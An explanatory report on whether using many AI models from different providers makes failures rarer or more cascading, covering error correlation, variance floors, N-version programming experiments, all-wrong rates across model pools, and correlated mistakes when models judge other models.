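# Does a diverse ecosystem of AI models make failures rarer or more cascading?

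## Two ways many models can fail at once

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. This ability lets it answer questions, write software or sort insurance claims. Providers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train these models and sell access to them. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, carries it out with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. An ensemble is a group of models that work on the same question and whose answers are combined into one by a rule such as an average or a majority vote.

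An organization or a whole industry can run all of its work on one provider's model or spread the work over several. A farmer who plants several varieties of potato may lose only one of them to a blight, and using several models could offer similar protection. But models from different companies also read each other's output, trade with each other and call each other as tools, and Reid and colleagues warn that such interactions can produce failures that no single organization's controls can address. Variety might therefore make failures rarer, or it might allow one failure to set off many.

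### Shared failures and cascades

Suppose three insurers that have no contact with each other use models from three different providers to read claims, and a badly worded clause leads all three models to the same wrong reading. Such agreement is common. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers.

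A sell-off can spread through a market even when every trading agent runs on a different model. One agent sells a large holding, and the price drops. This pushes a second agent past its loss limit, so it sells too. The price falls further, and a third agent sells. No agent has misread anything, and each sale may be sensible on its own.

The insurers suffered a shared failure, in which several systems fail on the same case or event without influencing one another. A cascade, which is what happened in the market, occurs when one system's failure or action causes others to fail. Researchers who study financial crises make much the same distinction between common exposure, where one shock hits many institutions at once, and contagion, where distress at one institution spreads to others. Ross and colleagues list a further channel, in which debt or crowded positions build up over time and then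 unwind abruptly.

A system can be vulnerable to one of these failures but not the other. If a hundred unconnected clinics use the same model to read scans, they will all miss the same unusual tumor, but no clinic's error can cause another's. Suppose instead that five models from five providers work in a chain, with the first extracting figures from a contract and the rest building on them. The models may have few errors in common, yet a single wrong figure can still carry through to the final payment. Real events can combine both kinds of failure. Ross and colleagues interpret the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, as a case of algorithms with similar heuristics acting in unison, though each algorithm was also trading at prices that other algorithms' orders had just moved.

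Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), express the separation mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider a population in which every agent runs on a different model and no shock hits all the agents directly. Each agent has its own losses and also takes on a fraction λ of its peers' average loss, because it imitates them or defers to them. If agents' own losses average μ, the population's average loss is μ/(1−λ). With λ at 0.2 in calm conditions, that is 1.25μ, and if λ rises to 0.6 under stress, it becomes 2.5μ. The average loss doubles even though no two agents share a model, and adding more agents does not reduce it. The result depends on λ rising under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture, and the parameters are illustrative. The example still shows that replacing one model with many does not logically rule out agents' losses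 moving together.

### What "diverse" can mean

People who recommend diversity often mean different things. Provider diversity is the number and relative shares of the companies whose models are in use. It is the easiest to count because it appears on invoices. Difference in behavior is how often the models give different outputs, and especially different errors, for the same input. An organization's models could behave very similarly even if they come from five providers, and they could differ a fair amount even if they all come from one.

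Response diversity is how differently the members of a system react to the same disturbance. The term comes from ecology, where it describes species that do the same job in an ecosystem but cope differently with, say, a drought. A system of different models can still lack it. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the agents all started with the same portfolio, so they reached their cash and inventory limits at similar times and responded similarly, whatever their model family. Conversely, if two funds ran the same model but one instructed it to sell when prices fall and the other instructed it to buy, their trades would partly offset each other in a crash.

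### Who supplies the models

In late 2026 a handful of companies supply most of the models that organizations use. Databricks, a data-software company, compiles an index from its customers' traffic. The proprietary families it lists are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. Its main open-weight suppliers, whose models anyone can download and run, are the Chinese companies Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1 the four best models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open.

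Which AI company ranks first depends on what a survey measures and sometimes on who conducts it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports in *2026* (2026) that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes an earlier survey of 100 executives by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI, which put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending on models. Google leads in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), where 68% of enterprises use Google Cloud or Gemini in production and 41% use OpenAI, but Google's figure may include companies that rent its computers without using its models. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) found that OpenAI led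 in software for building agents, with 33% of 162 enterprises, followed by Google with 24% and Anthropic with 11%.

The spending figures consistently show a concentrated market. The standard index of concentration, the sum of each provider's squared market share, is about 0.41 on Menlo Ventures' numbers, the same as in a market of roughly two and a half equal-sized providers. Menlo estimates that open models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage. All such numbers are rough. Lambert, who maintains a public collection of data on open models, calls the available measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

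Many organizations already pay more than one AI provider. Among businesses that use the spending platform Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI at all, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). At least 28.6% of all the businesses, about half of those that paid for AI, must therefore have paid both companies. The share of Databricks' gateway customers that had used only one provider fell from 64% in July to 28% by November 2, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Some of that drop comes from the way Databricks counts, because its tally starts on July 20 and never resets. A company that tried a second provider once, in August, still counts as a user of two in November.

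A company can also pay two providers without having two models on the same task. If it writes code with Claude and answers customers with GPT, each job still depends on one model, and the company may not be able to move a job to the other model when one fails. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes a survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year, and 70% of those needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering to do it. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median enterprise runs three agent-coordination platforms at once. Running several platforms adds variety, and probably connections as well.

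### Error correlation and the variance floor

Using several models on the same task protects an organization less when their errors are correlated, meaning that the models err together more often than their separate error rates imply. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, both will be wrong on 1% of questions (0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but on 5.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

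The same quantity limits what an average can achieve. Let N models each estimate a number, let σ² be the variance of a single model's error (the usual measure of how widely it scatters), and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of size σ², one for each model, and N(N−1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² turns the sum into an average, and after rearranging:

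Variance of the average = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The left-hand term shrinks toward zero as N grows. The right-hand term does not contain N at all, so it stays however many models join. That remainder, ρσ², is the variance floor. With σ² set to 1, the numbers are:

| Number of models (N) | Variance if ρ = 0 | Variance if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

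Averaging a hundred models with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a hundredth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred models reduces the variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones would, and most of the reduction comes from the first few models.

A correlation of 0.5 is close to what Ross and colleagues found when they gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that could be explained by the gap between the market price and the asset's true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for the group, so ρ was about half. Because the remainder includes any reaction unrelated to that gap, and some of those reactions may be reasonable, ρ measures how similarly the models behave more than how similarly they err.

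Mixing model families lowers the floor but may not remove it. Ross and colleagues divide each agent's remainder into a part shared by its model family, a part shared by all agents because they face the same environment, and a part unique to that agent. If the three parts were equally large, the correlation would be two thirds between two agents from the same family and one third between two agents from different families. Switching from one family to many would then halve the floor. The remaining half would come from the environment, which stays the same whichever providers are chosen.

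The formula also leaves out errors that every model makes all the time, because variance measures only scatter around the mean. If every model in an ensemble overestimates a cost by 10%, the average also overestimates it by 10%, even when ρ is zero.

### What "rarer" and "more cascading" would mean as measurements

Using different models can make it rarer for all of them to fail at once but more common for at least one to fail. Suppose five organizations each rely on a model that is wrong on 10% of cases. If they all use the same model, all five are wrong on 10% of cases and none is wrong on the rest. If they use five models with independent errors, all five are wrong on one case in 100,000, but at least one is wrong on 41% of cases. The average number of errors per case is 0.5 either way.

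That is usually a good exchange for separate organizations, and an excellent one for an ensemble that votes, since the models back each other up and a majority of the five is wrong on less than 1% of cases. It is a bad exchange for a chain in which each model builds on the previous one's output and nobody catches mistakes, because every model has to be right and 41% of cases now go wrong somewhere.

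The size of failures has to be measured separately, because the average loss over all occasions can hide large, rare losses. Nagaraj and Lee use the average loss over the worst few percent of occasions. If a flaw in a shared model strikes on 1% of occasions and every user loses 100 units each time, the expected loss is 1 unit per user. The average over the worst 5% of occasions is 20 units per user, however many users there are.

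How much failures cascade can be measured by the average number of further failures that an initial failure directly causes. In Nagaraj and Lee's model this number, the branching ratio, is the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses a link. If each agent has ten links and the chance is 9%, the ratio is 0.9, and a failure dies out after reaching a few agents. If the chance is 11%, the ratio is 1.1, and a failure can reach a fixed share of the population, however large the population is. That share, S, solves S = 1 − e^(−bS), where b is the branching ratio. It is about 18% of agents at a ratio of 1.1, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2.

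Diversity can raise or lower this ratio. A malicious prompt that works on one model may fail on another, which lowers the chance that a failure spreads between them. But if a diverse population of specialized agents also interacts more, failures have more links to spread through. Ecologists have debated a similar trade-off in food webs for decades.

Predictability is how well tests before deployment forecast the frequency and size of failures. Testing each model alone measures its error rate but not ρ or the branching ratio, so two populations with identical test scores can fail in very different ways. Shared failures are easier to forecast than cascades, because testers can run all the models on the same questions and count how often they err together, though the count applies only to questions like those in the test. For cascades, when the branching ratio is near 1, a small change in how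 often failures cross a link determines whether a large outbreak is possible. Even when the ratio is well above 1, the result varies from one occasion to the next. At a ratio of 1.5, a failure that starts at a random agent has a 58% chance of spreading to more than half the population and a 42% chance of fizzling out.

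## Why separately built systems fail on the same inputs

N-version programming, a method that dates from 1978, uses variety to catch software errors. Several teams each write a version of the same program from the same specification, without consulting each other. Every version then runs on every input, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and fail independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

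By the mid-1980s, a two-version form of the method was in service in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 and on Swedish State Railways around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed. Some even suggested that hobbyists could supply versions by mail order, since the vote would mask their errors. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe these examples and test their shared assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

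### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

For an experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a new set of tests for each version, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran every version on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

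Each version was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference on paper but does in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, covered only one of the two possible arrangements. This omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Versions from both universities shared faults.

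About half of all the faults involved two or more versions. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing may catch the slips that only one programmer makes but miss the misunderstandings that many programmers share. If so, debugging each program separately could make the remaining errors more alike.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Most of the students had little professional experience, which is a possible objection, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version with several faults that other versions shared. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covered a single problem,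 and that no version was much longer than 1,000 lines.

Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson examined every possible group of three versions, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. The average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, so the average group failed on roughly 70. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one. Reliability also varied widely, and some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

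### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail on the same inputs even if the teams that wrote them had no contact. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why, starting from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Of all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. θ is higher for harder inputs.

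Now two teams each write a program independently. On a particular input x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x), because neither team influences the other. The chance that both fail on a randomly drawn input is the average of θ² over all inputs. Since the variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, that gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

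Here E stands for the average over inputs. E[θ] is the chance that a single program fails, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds that. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that programs fail with probability 0.01 on 90% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10%. A single program then fails with probability 0.059. Two programs would both fail with probability 0.059², or 0.0035, if their failures were independent. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.0251, about seven times as high.

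The excess arises because one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard. If the first program fails, there is an 85% chance that the input is one of the hard ones, so the second program's chance of failing rises from about 6% to about 43%. Although the programs' authors have only the problem in common, the correlation between the two programs' errors is 0.39.

In this example, a majority vote of three programs is wrong on 5.0% of inputs, hardly better than the 5.9% for a single program, because the majority is still wrong half the time on the hard inputs. If the three programs failed independently, each on 5.9% of inputs, the majority would be wrong on 1.0%. Adding more programs cannot bring the rate below 5%. If θ were 0.6 on the hard inputs, adding programs would eventually make the vote worse than a single program. A single program would fail on 6.9% of inputs, a majority of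 seven on 7.1%, and a majority of a very large number on 10%.

Eckhardt and Lee also give a milder illustration, in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail and the average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, achieving that rate takes seventeen programs.

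The result depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on its average level. Programs that fail on 30% of inputs still fail independently if they have the same 30% chance of failing on every input. Researchers disagree about whether agreement that comes only from hard inputs should count as algorithmic monoculture. But as Knight and Leveson point out, the reason programs fail together doesn't matter to anyone who depends on a backup.

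### Methods with different weak spots

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams work in the same way, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B:

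P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the example above, suppose that method B also has trouble with 10% of inputs, but a different 10%. Each program still fails with probability 0.059, but the chance that both fail drops to 0.0011, less than a third of the 0.0035 expected if they failed independently. This drop occurs only because the programs have trouble with different inputs. If both methods struggle with exactly the same inputs, the covariance equals the variance, and the result is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's.

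Airbus required this kind of diversity in the A320's flight-control software, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, which it relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Keeping teams apart can therefore cause errors as well as prevent them.

The theory was also hard to apply. Finding out which inputs are hard under a method requires building many programs with it and seeing where they fail. In 1989 each program took a team of people to write, but language models can now write such programs with little human effort.

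### Programs written by language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. Twenty-three models, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each wrote the missile program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

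Writing programs in different languages is the kind of difference in method Littlewood and Miller had in mind, but it barely changed which inputs caused joint failures. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which two or more programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 such inputs in total, so at least 416 of them caused joint failures in all three languages.

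Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and thought it did not cause the shared faults they examined. If Ron and colleagues are right, using models from more providers would not have solved the problem, because every model would still have received the same specification.

Voting reduced failures here too. The average program failed on 387 inputs and the average group of three on 131, a reduction of two thirds. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

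A single program is little evidence about software in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five solutions to every problem in each of five programming languages with each of three prompt styles, for a total of about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

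They then simulated majority votes. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a vote among three 90% and a vote among five 91%. To judge how much of the possible benefit this was, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how reliable the same groups would have been if their members had failed independently. Voting captured 43% of that potential gain with three programs and 44% with five. The share depended on what varied within the group:

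| What varies among the five programs | Share of potential gain if all five are the same in this respect | Share if they are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped by far the most. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, even though one style of prompt explicitly asked for unconventional solutions. The benefit of mixing also depended on which models were used. Groups of five drawn from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash captured 69% of the potential gain, while one pair of small models did slightly worse with voting than without it.

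Similarity between the models does not explain the whole shortfall. The calculation for independent programs assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that when difficulty varies, even programs by unrelated authors would do worse than that calculation predicts. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by analyzing ordinary tests separately from edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Failures overlapped more than expected under independence in both groups, and the excess was larger for edge cases.

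The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that counting different patterns of failure could exaggerate how varied the failures were. On one problem, which required working out how values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, without examining the layout.

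No combination of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 97%. Voting can easily do worse than a strong model alone, because two weaker models that share a mistake outvote it.

These results come from contest problems with clear specifications and from models that were mostly small or older, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest systems of late 2026. Voting can still be useful, because an organization often can't tell in advance which model will be best at its task. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against getting an unusually bad version.

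### The all-wrong rate

A router is a program that predicts which model will answer a question best and sends the question to that model. With a perfect router, weak models could not outvote strong ones, but the system would still fail on any question that every model in the pool gets wrong. The share of such questions is the all-wrong rate, β.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β, the share of questions that every member model gets wrong, to limit the accuracy of any system that returns one of its members' answers. Such a system may take a vote, use a router, or try a cheap model first and turn to a stronger one when the cheap model's confidence appears low. When every member is wrong, any answer the system could return is also wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1−β.

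The limit doesn't apply to systems that can give an answer none of their members gave. If three models estimate a $100 cost as $90, $95 and $115, all three are wrong but their average is right. The relevant limit for such averages is the variance floor.

A perfect router fails only on questions that every model gets wrong. If β is the share of such questions, routing can improve on the best single model's accuracy by at most that model's error rate minus β. For example, if the best model is wrong on 10% of questions and all the models are wrong on the same 8%, choosing perfectly among them gains only two percentage points.

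Companies that combine models usually look at error correlations between pairs of models, but these do not determine β once there are three or more models. Chen proves this with an example that fits on four yes-or-no questions. The table lists the models that are wrong on each question in two different pools:

| Question | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
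| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both pools, every model is wrong on half of the questions. Every pair is wrong together on exactly one question in four, as independence would predict, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet β is zero in the first pool and one quarter in the second, so a perfect router would get every question right in the first pool but only three out of four in the second.

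A majority vote reverses the ranking, because it is wrong on three of the four questions in the first pool and on only one in the second. So β limits what a combination can achieve, but it isn't enough to predict how well a particular rule will do. Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to work out either the limit or the rule's performance.

### How often 67 models were all wrong

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many smaller models. The main test was MATH-500, a set of competition problems with definite answers, and 330 of the problems had an answer from every model. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of those, so β was 0.052. If the models had erred independently, the chance of all 67 missing a given question would have been less than one in a billion billion, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

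Chen also compared the result with a prediction based on correlations between pairs of language models. The prediction used a Gaussian copula, a statistical model in which every language model has a hidden score on each question and answers wrongly when the score is too low. Chen set the correlations between these scores to match how often each of the 2,211 pairs erred together. This predicted a β of 0.023, or about 8 questions, less than half of the 17 observed. Gaussian copulas produced a similar shortfall when credit analysts used them to price bundles of loans.

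The gap grows with the number of models. In a simpler version of the calculation, which uses a single average correlation, the prediction is exact for two models and about 2.5 times too low for all 67. Chen explains this with a model in which a fraction π of questions defeats everyone, while on the remaining questions each of m models errs independently with probability α:

β = π + (1−π)αᵐ

Suppose that every model is wrong on 5% of questions (π = 0.05) and that each model independently has a 20% chance of being wrong on each of the rest (α = 0.2). A single model is then wrong on 24% of questions, two models are both wrong on 8.8%, and five are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models barely lowers this figure, because every model is still wrong on the same 5% of questions, for which Eckhardt and Lee's θ is 1. A Gaussian copula matched to the same pairs of models gives every model some chance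 of being right on each question, so its prediction for β keeps falling toward zero as more models are added.

Chen found a similar pattern in programming, where all 18 models failed on the same five of 63 hard contest problems, for a β of 0.079. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the result depended on the format. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, all 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, for a β of 0.127.

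Guessing explains part of that difference. With 52 models and a short list of options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly, and an organization can't know which one did. A low β on multiple-choice questions may overstate how well the models can back each other up. The free-response pool was also smaller, and removing models from a pool can only raise β. The free-response figure also depends on how strictly five AI judges marked the answers. It was 0.038 if one judge's approval was enough and 0.241 if all five had to approve.

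All these estimates rest on few events. Every model got 17 of the 330 MATH-500 questions wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval for β of 0.030 to 0.081. Even the lower end is above the predicted 0.023, so the excess is probably real, but its size is uncertain. An error in the answer key could also make it seem that every model had failed a question, and a few such errors among the 17 would account for much of the excess. The programming estimate rests on only five events, and its interval runs from 0.026 to 0.176.

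The pool also had no models built to reason at length before answering, and its best model solved only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems. Stronger models would lower β, since β cannot exceed the best model's error rate.

The combinations Chen tested fell well short of the limit. On MATH-500, a perfect router would have scored 94.8%, about 11 points more than the best model. Chen did not train a router on those problems but tried several on an easier mix of questions with 15 models. None did much better than always using the best model, and one, which asked GPT-5 mini to choose, sent every question to the same model. Voting did worse than routing, scoring on average 2 points below the group's best member on the easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones, across all 455 possible groups of three models.

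Combining different models helped when they were about equally accurate. Chen took six models of similar accuracy and compared votes among them with votes among repeated answers from the best single model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across the repeated answers. With three answers per vote, the mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and it was ahead in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On MATH-500, where errors were more correlated across models, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

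An organization can estimate β for its own work by running all of its models on one set of questions with known answers and counting those that every model gets wrong. Estimating a small β takes many questions. None of Chen's 130 science questions was answered wrong by every model, but that result is still compatible with a β of up to about 3%. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

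## How similar the errors of different providers' models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same questions. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, 349 mostly open-weight models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, usually with ten options. On HELM, Stanford University's leaderboard, 71 models from 15 companies answered 14,042 questions with four options. The newest models in the data, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024.

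Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, the average pair did so 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than random choice would.

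Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 70% of the models that err pick the same one of three wrong options and 15% pick each of the others, two unrelated models will match 53.5% of the time when both err (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Much of the 60% agreement on HELM could therefore come from plausible wrong options.

A vote among models is less useful when they choose the same wrong option. Suppose 15 models vote on a four-option question and six are right. If the other nine split evenly among the wrong options, the right answer wins six to three. If eight of the nine choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses eight to six. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions,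 compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Provider, architecture and accuracy

To find out which models err alike, Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. The table gives the change in how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, in percentage points:

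| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both models come from the same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Both models have the same architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, the similarity of two models' errors depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they shared a provider. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. The figure was about 74% for two models from different companies that were each more accurate than roughly five sixths of the others. An organization that buys the best model from each of several providers may therefore see less varied errors than if it chose models at random.

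On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company or architecture had a slightly larger effect than accuracy. Many models there are modified copies of a few open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Two models with the same architecture may therefore share much of their training, and the regression can't fully separate the effects of architecture and training.

### Measuring similarity with CAPA

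Counting identical wrong answers ignores each model's confidence in its answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure that uses the probability each model gives to every option.

The calculation starts with observed agreement. This is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, the chance is the product of the two models' probabilities for the same option, summed over all the options.

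The next step is to work out how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and let k be the number of options. CAPA assumes that independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options:

Chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)/(k−1)

The left-hand term is agreement on the right answer, and the other is agreement on a wrong one. CAPA is then the excess agreement as a share of the largest excess possible:

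CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always completely sure of their answers. If they were independent, they would agree on 65.3% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3). If they are actually both right on 72% and choose the same wrong option on another 8%, they agree on 80%, and CAPA is 0.42. A score of zero means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

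An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers. Two models that always give different wrong answers therefore get a perfect similarity score, whereas CAPA counts their answers as disagreements.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects. Greater confidence could raise CAPA scores even if the models' preferred answers were no more alike, because two models that put high probability on the same answers score higher than two that spread their probability across answers in the same way. But Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so confidence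 probably doesn't explain the whole increase in similarity.

The pattern has exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far several models' responses deviated from what was wanted on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with each other. With 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Even 0.4 is far below 0.90, so some pairs of strong models from different providers may differ a good deal on some kinds of work.

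### When one model judges another

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the work of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. If the grading model makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, it will accept wrong answers.

Suppose a judge model that would get 80 of 100 four-option questions right grades a model that gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own. If the two models choose the same wrong option on a third of their joint errors, as they would by chance, the judge accepts 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the resulting score of 60 happens to be correct. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of their joint errors, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and the score rises to 64.

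Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't identify the right answer to a question it gets wrong.

Choosing a judge from another company does not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without access to the correct answers. A Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Each judge also tended to give higher scores to unrelated models if they had a higher CAPA similarity to itself. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged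 from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. All nine judges were open models from families released in 2024.

A panel of judges helps less if its members err together. The formula for the variance floor implies that N models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ reduce the variance as much as N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent models would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and found an average error correlation of 0.44 among six leading proprietary models, so the six were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Changing provider added almost no independence within this group, since judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini.

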